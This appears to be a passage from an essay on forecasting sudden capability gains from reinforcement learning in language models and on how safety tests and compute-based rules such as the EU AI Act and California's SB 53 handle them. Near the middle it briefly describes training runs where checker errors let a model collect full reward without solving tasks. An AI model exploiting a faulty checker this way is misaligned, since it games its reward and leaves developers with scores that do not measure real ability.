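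Jumps caused by new algorithms come with the least warning. An outsider cannot measure a trick that nobody has published, and MiniMax's change in numerical precision would not have looked important beforehand. Once a change is known, its effect may be easier to foresee. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) asked language models to rank pairs of training runs that differed by a code change. The change took effect only after the part of the run that the models could see. Given a description of the change, the two best models ranked all 36 pairs correctly. Picking whichever run was ahead so far gave the right order for 46% of pairs.

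If the main obstacle was that too few people believed the method would work, existing models may have unused ability that any laboratory might bring out at any time. Researchers can look for it by comparing a model's ordinary score with the best score it can reach with many samples, longer answers or a little training. A wide gap means that a gain is available. When the gain arrives depends on budgets and on who persuades whom, as it did at OpenAI in 2023, and outsiders rarely see those decisions.

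### Searching for rare right answers

A base model's pass@k is the most direct indicator, and Bansal and colleagues suggest measuring it before reinforcement learning as a check that takes little compute. It takes much more when success is rare. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 tries, a tester needs about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing one right answer. A set of 1,000 such problems would require about 30 million samples, nearly six times as many as R1-Zero's whole training run.

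Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, predict pass@k from fewer samples than the standard formula, which needs at least k per problem. A common shortcut fits a straight line to the results for small k, on logarithmic scales, and extends it, but the results often deviate from that line at larger k. Kazdan and colleagues instead assume that the problems' success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. They fit the curve to the counts of right and wrong answers and keep giving the next sample to whichever problem looks hardest. With a total of 10,000 samples, their predictions came much closer than those of the older methods to results from 10,000 samples per problem.

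This helps with repeated sampling, but it assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, and training changes that chance. A good estimate of pass@k for large k therefore shows how often the current model would succeed with more tries, but predicting how training on those successes will change the model requires further evidence.

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) shows how such a test can miss a large gain. Qu taught three small language models two operations on five-digit strings: moving the first digit to the end, and adding three to the first digit. All three could do each operation by itself almost perfectly. Qu then gave each model 64 tries at each of 150 test problems that combined the operations, and no model got any of its 9,600 answers right. After the same reinforcement learning, two models still solved nothing, while the third, Gemma-3-1B, averaged 47.6% over three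 runs.

Qu then checked Gemma's logs and found that, before training, the model had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 tries. If the 150 test problems were equally hard, Gemma would be expected to solve fewer than one of them in 64 tries each, and would have about a 64% chance of solving none. Zero was therefore the most likely score, even for a model that was about to improve greatly.

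The test was still useful overall. Nine of the model versions Qu prepared scored zero in 64 tries, and eight of them stayed at zero after training. When the three models that knew both operations were also given 100 worked examples of combinations, all three solved some test problems before training and then gained 27 to 43 points. Checking the separate skills added little, because the two models that failed had them as fully as the one that succeeded.

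The experiment used toy tasks and models of under 2 billion parameters. But its lesson, to measure pass@k on the problems the model will train on as well as on the final test, probably also applies to larger models and realistic tasks. Qwen2.5-7B's gain on AIME, for example, came from practice on easier problems that it could already solve.

### Fine-tuning a weaker model

Another method tries to foresee a stronger model by giving a weaker one some extra help. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, started from the fact that a weak base model may score no better than chance on a task when it sees only a few examples in its prompt. Fine-tuning on the task makes scores rise above chance at an earlier stage of pre-training, and more fine-tuning data moves that point earlier still. They described the shift with the formula

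E(D) = k (log D)^α + C

Here E is the pre-training loss at which the ability appears, D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and k, α and C are constants fitted to the results. Setting D to the few examples in an ordinary prompt predicts the loss at which future models will show the ability without fine-tuning. On tasks including GSM8K, the method predicted this loss closely, and in the best cases it needed only models trained with a quarter of the compute required to reach it.

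A fourfold lead in compute is useful for planning pre-training, but Snell and colleagues were predicting the abilities of larger base models, not what reinforcement learning would add to the same model. Fine-tuning on long chains of thought would have come closer to predicting that gain, as DeepSeek's success with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model suggests. However, those chains came from R1, so before a reasoning model existed, people would have had to write the examples for this test.

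Kang and colleagues found in 2025 that models with higher scores after supervised fine-tuning sometimes ended up worse after reinforcement learning, so a fine-tuned score is also an unreliable forecast. Pass@k for large k and the prediction error on examples held back from fine-tuning predicted the final result much better. Together with Bansal and colleagues' checkpoints, these results indicate that the variety of a model's right answers is a better guide than its average score.

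### Extending a curve

Forecasting is easiest once a laboratory has a stable recipe and has started the run. The S-shaped law of Khatri and colleagues worked well on their longest run, although they usually leave out the earliest hours when they fit it. Including those hours gave the same ceiling for that run, but leaving them out matters more for poor recipes, whose early progress often stalls or wobbles. Their starting recipe became unstable after about 3,500 hours, and a curve fitted before then would not have predicted this.

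A bigger weakness is that the curve only describes problems like those in training. In runs with small batches, Khatri and colleagues saw scores on problems held back from training keep rising while scores on other tests stopped improving. Cheng and colleagues gave Qwen and Gemma models identical mathematics training, and on many tasks outside mathematics one model got better while the other got worse. They also found that average scores were steadier than scores on individual tests. So a laboratory can predict a model's mathematics score or overall average with some confidence, but is much less able to predict a particular ability it did not train for.

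A flat curve is hard to interpret too. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) traces most plateaus in that model's training to one of three faults: questions that were too easy, questions that were impossible within the rollout budget, or errors in the checker or data that made a shortcut easier than real reasoning. Fixing any of these can restart progress. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) describes runs in which consistent errors in the checker let the model collect full reward whether or not it solved the task. The recorded reward then rises quickly to its maximum and does not measure ability.

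Zhao and colleagues tested how well anyone can read a run from its beginning. They collected 682 real training runs and showed forecasters the first 20% of each, together with the settings and code. They scored forecasts as

skill = 1 − (forecast error / error from repeating the last value)

so 0 means no better than assuming that nothing will change. On smooth pre-training and fine-tuning curves, the best language model reached 0.66 and the best curve-fitting method 0.62. On reinforcement learning the figures were 0.43 and 0.13. Knowing the settings and the purpose of a run therefore helps when the curve is noisy. But no method could reliably tell in advance which runs would fail.

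Signals inside a network may give earlier warning of a jump than scores do. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 small networks that differed only in their random seed and recorded when each learned to copy a pattern from earlier in the text. Researchers already knew that this skill depends on a simpler part of the network that attends to the previous token. That part formed about 975 steps before the skill appeared, or roughly 15% of the run, while a warning based on the training loss came only 50 steps ahead. Howe then fixed the prediction rule and tested it on new networks, and the skill appeared within the predicted interval in 19 of 20.

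Howe deliberately looked for a weak point in the rule and found one. In an artificial language where looking at the previous token is useful in itself, the warning appeared in all 10 networks that could never learn to copy. Combining it with an early sign of copying removed these false alarms. Across 80 runs, the warning came on average 84% of the way to the point where the skill appeared. If the same proportion held for a run like R1-Zero's, the warning for an ability that appeared at step 8,000 would come at about step 6,700, or one day earlier. But the networks were tiny and trained on ordinary text prediction, and for most abilities nobody knows which part of the network to watch.

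### Safety tests made before training ends

R1-Zero gained 62 points on AIME in only about eight days of training. If a dangerous ability rose as quickly, a developer's test for it at the end of pre-training would be badly out of date within days.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, takes account of this. Developers who sign it agree to run lighter tests at set points during a model's development and use, and they can define those points by time, training compute or stage of development. The choice matters because a rule requiring a new test after, say, every doubling of compute would not have triggered one for R1-Zero's run, which added only 3.75% to the compute of pre-training.

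The explanations also suggest what an early test should include. If training mostly makes rare successes common, testers should take many samples and treat even a few right answers as a serious sign. If long answers matter, they should set the generation budget at least as high as the finished model's. They can also try a short run of reinforcement learning on a safe substitute for the dangerous task. OpenAI's early version of o1 and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning suggest that a small run can reveal a good deal.

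A short training run can also miss a coming jump. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, the success rate was still below 1% after 400 steps of training on full solutions. About 50 steps later, it began to climb towards 100%. Reports of a negative result should therefore include the number of samples and training steps behind it. Howe argues that warning systems also need to be tested on models that developers have deliberately prevented from learning the ability, because otherwise nobody can tell how often the systems raise false alarms.

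Post-training has no clear end when a model's weights are public, because others can continue it. Alibaba could not have tested the version of its 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek later trained. The developer of an open model therefore has to consider how much others could improve it with a modest budget and a better teacher model.

### Rules based on training compute

Laws often use training compute to decide which models need the most scrutiny, because it is known early and hard to dispute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets its threshold for frontier models at 10²⁶ and explicitly counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

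Counting reinforcement learning would have made almost no difference to R1-Zero's compute total. Epoch AI estimates that pre-training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. R1-Zero's run added about 10²³, which leaves the total below a third of the European limit. The rules for companies that modify someone else's model would not have applied to it either. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines say that such a company generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. R1-Zero's run used about a ninth of that threshold.

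How much this matters depends on which explanation holds for the next gain. If progress comes mainly from larger reinforcement learning runs, as it seems to have done after o1, total training compute will reflect it once those runs approach the size of pre-training. Total training compute would not reflect gains from a method that uses little compute to bring out unused ability, or from letting a finished model think for longer, which needs no training.

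Compute limits therefore work better as a first filter than as a measure of what a model can do. Under the AI Act, the Commission can also classify a model below the limit as a systemic risk on other grounds, including its capabilities. To do so in time, it would need test results from after post-training, or early tests that account for what post-training can add.
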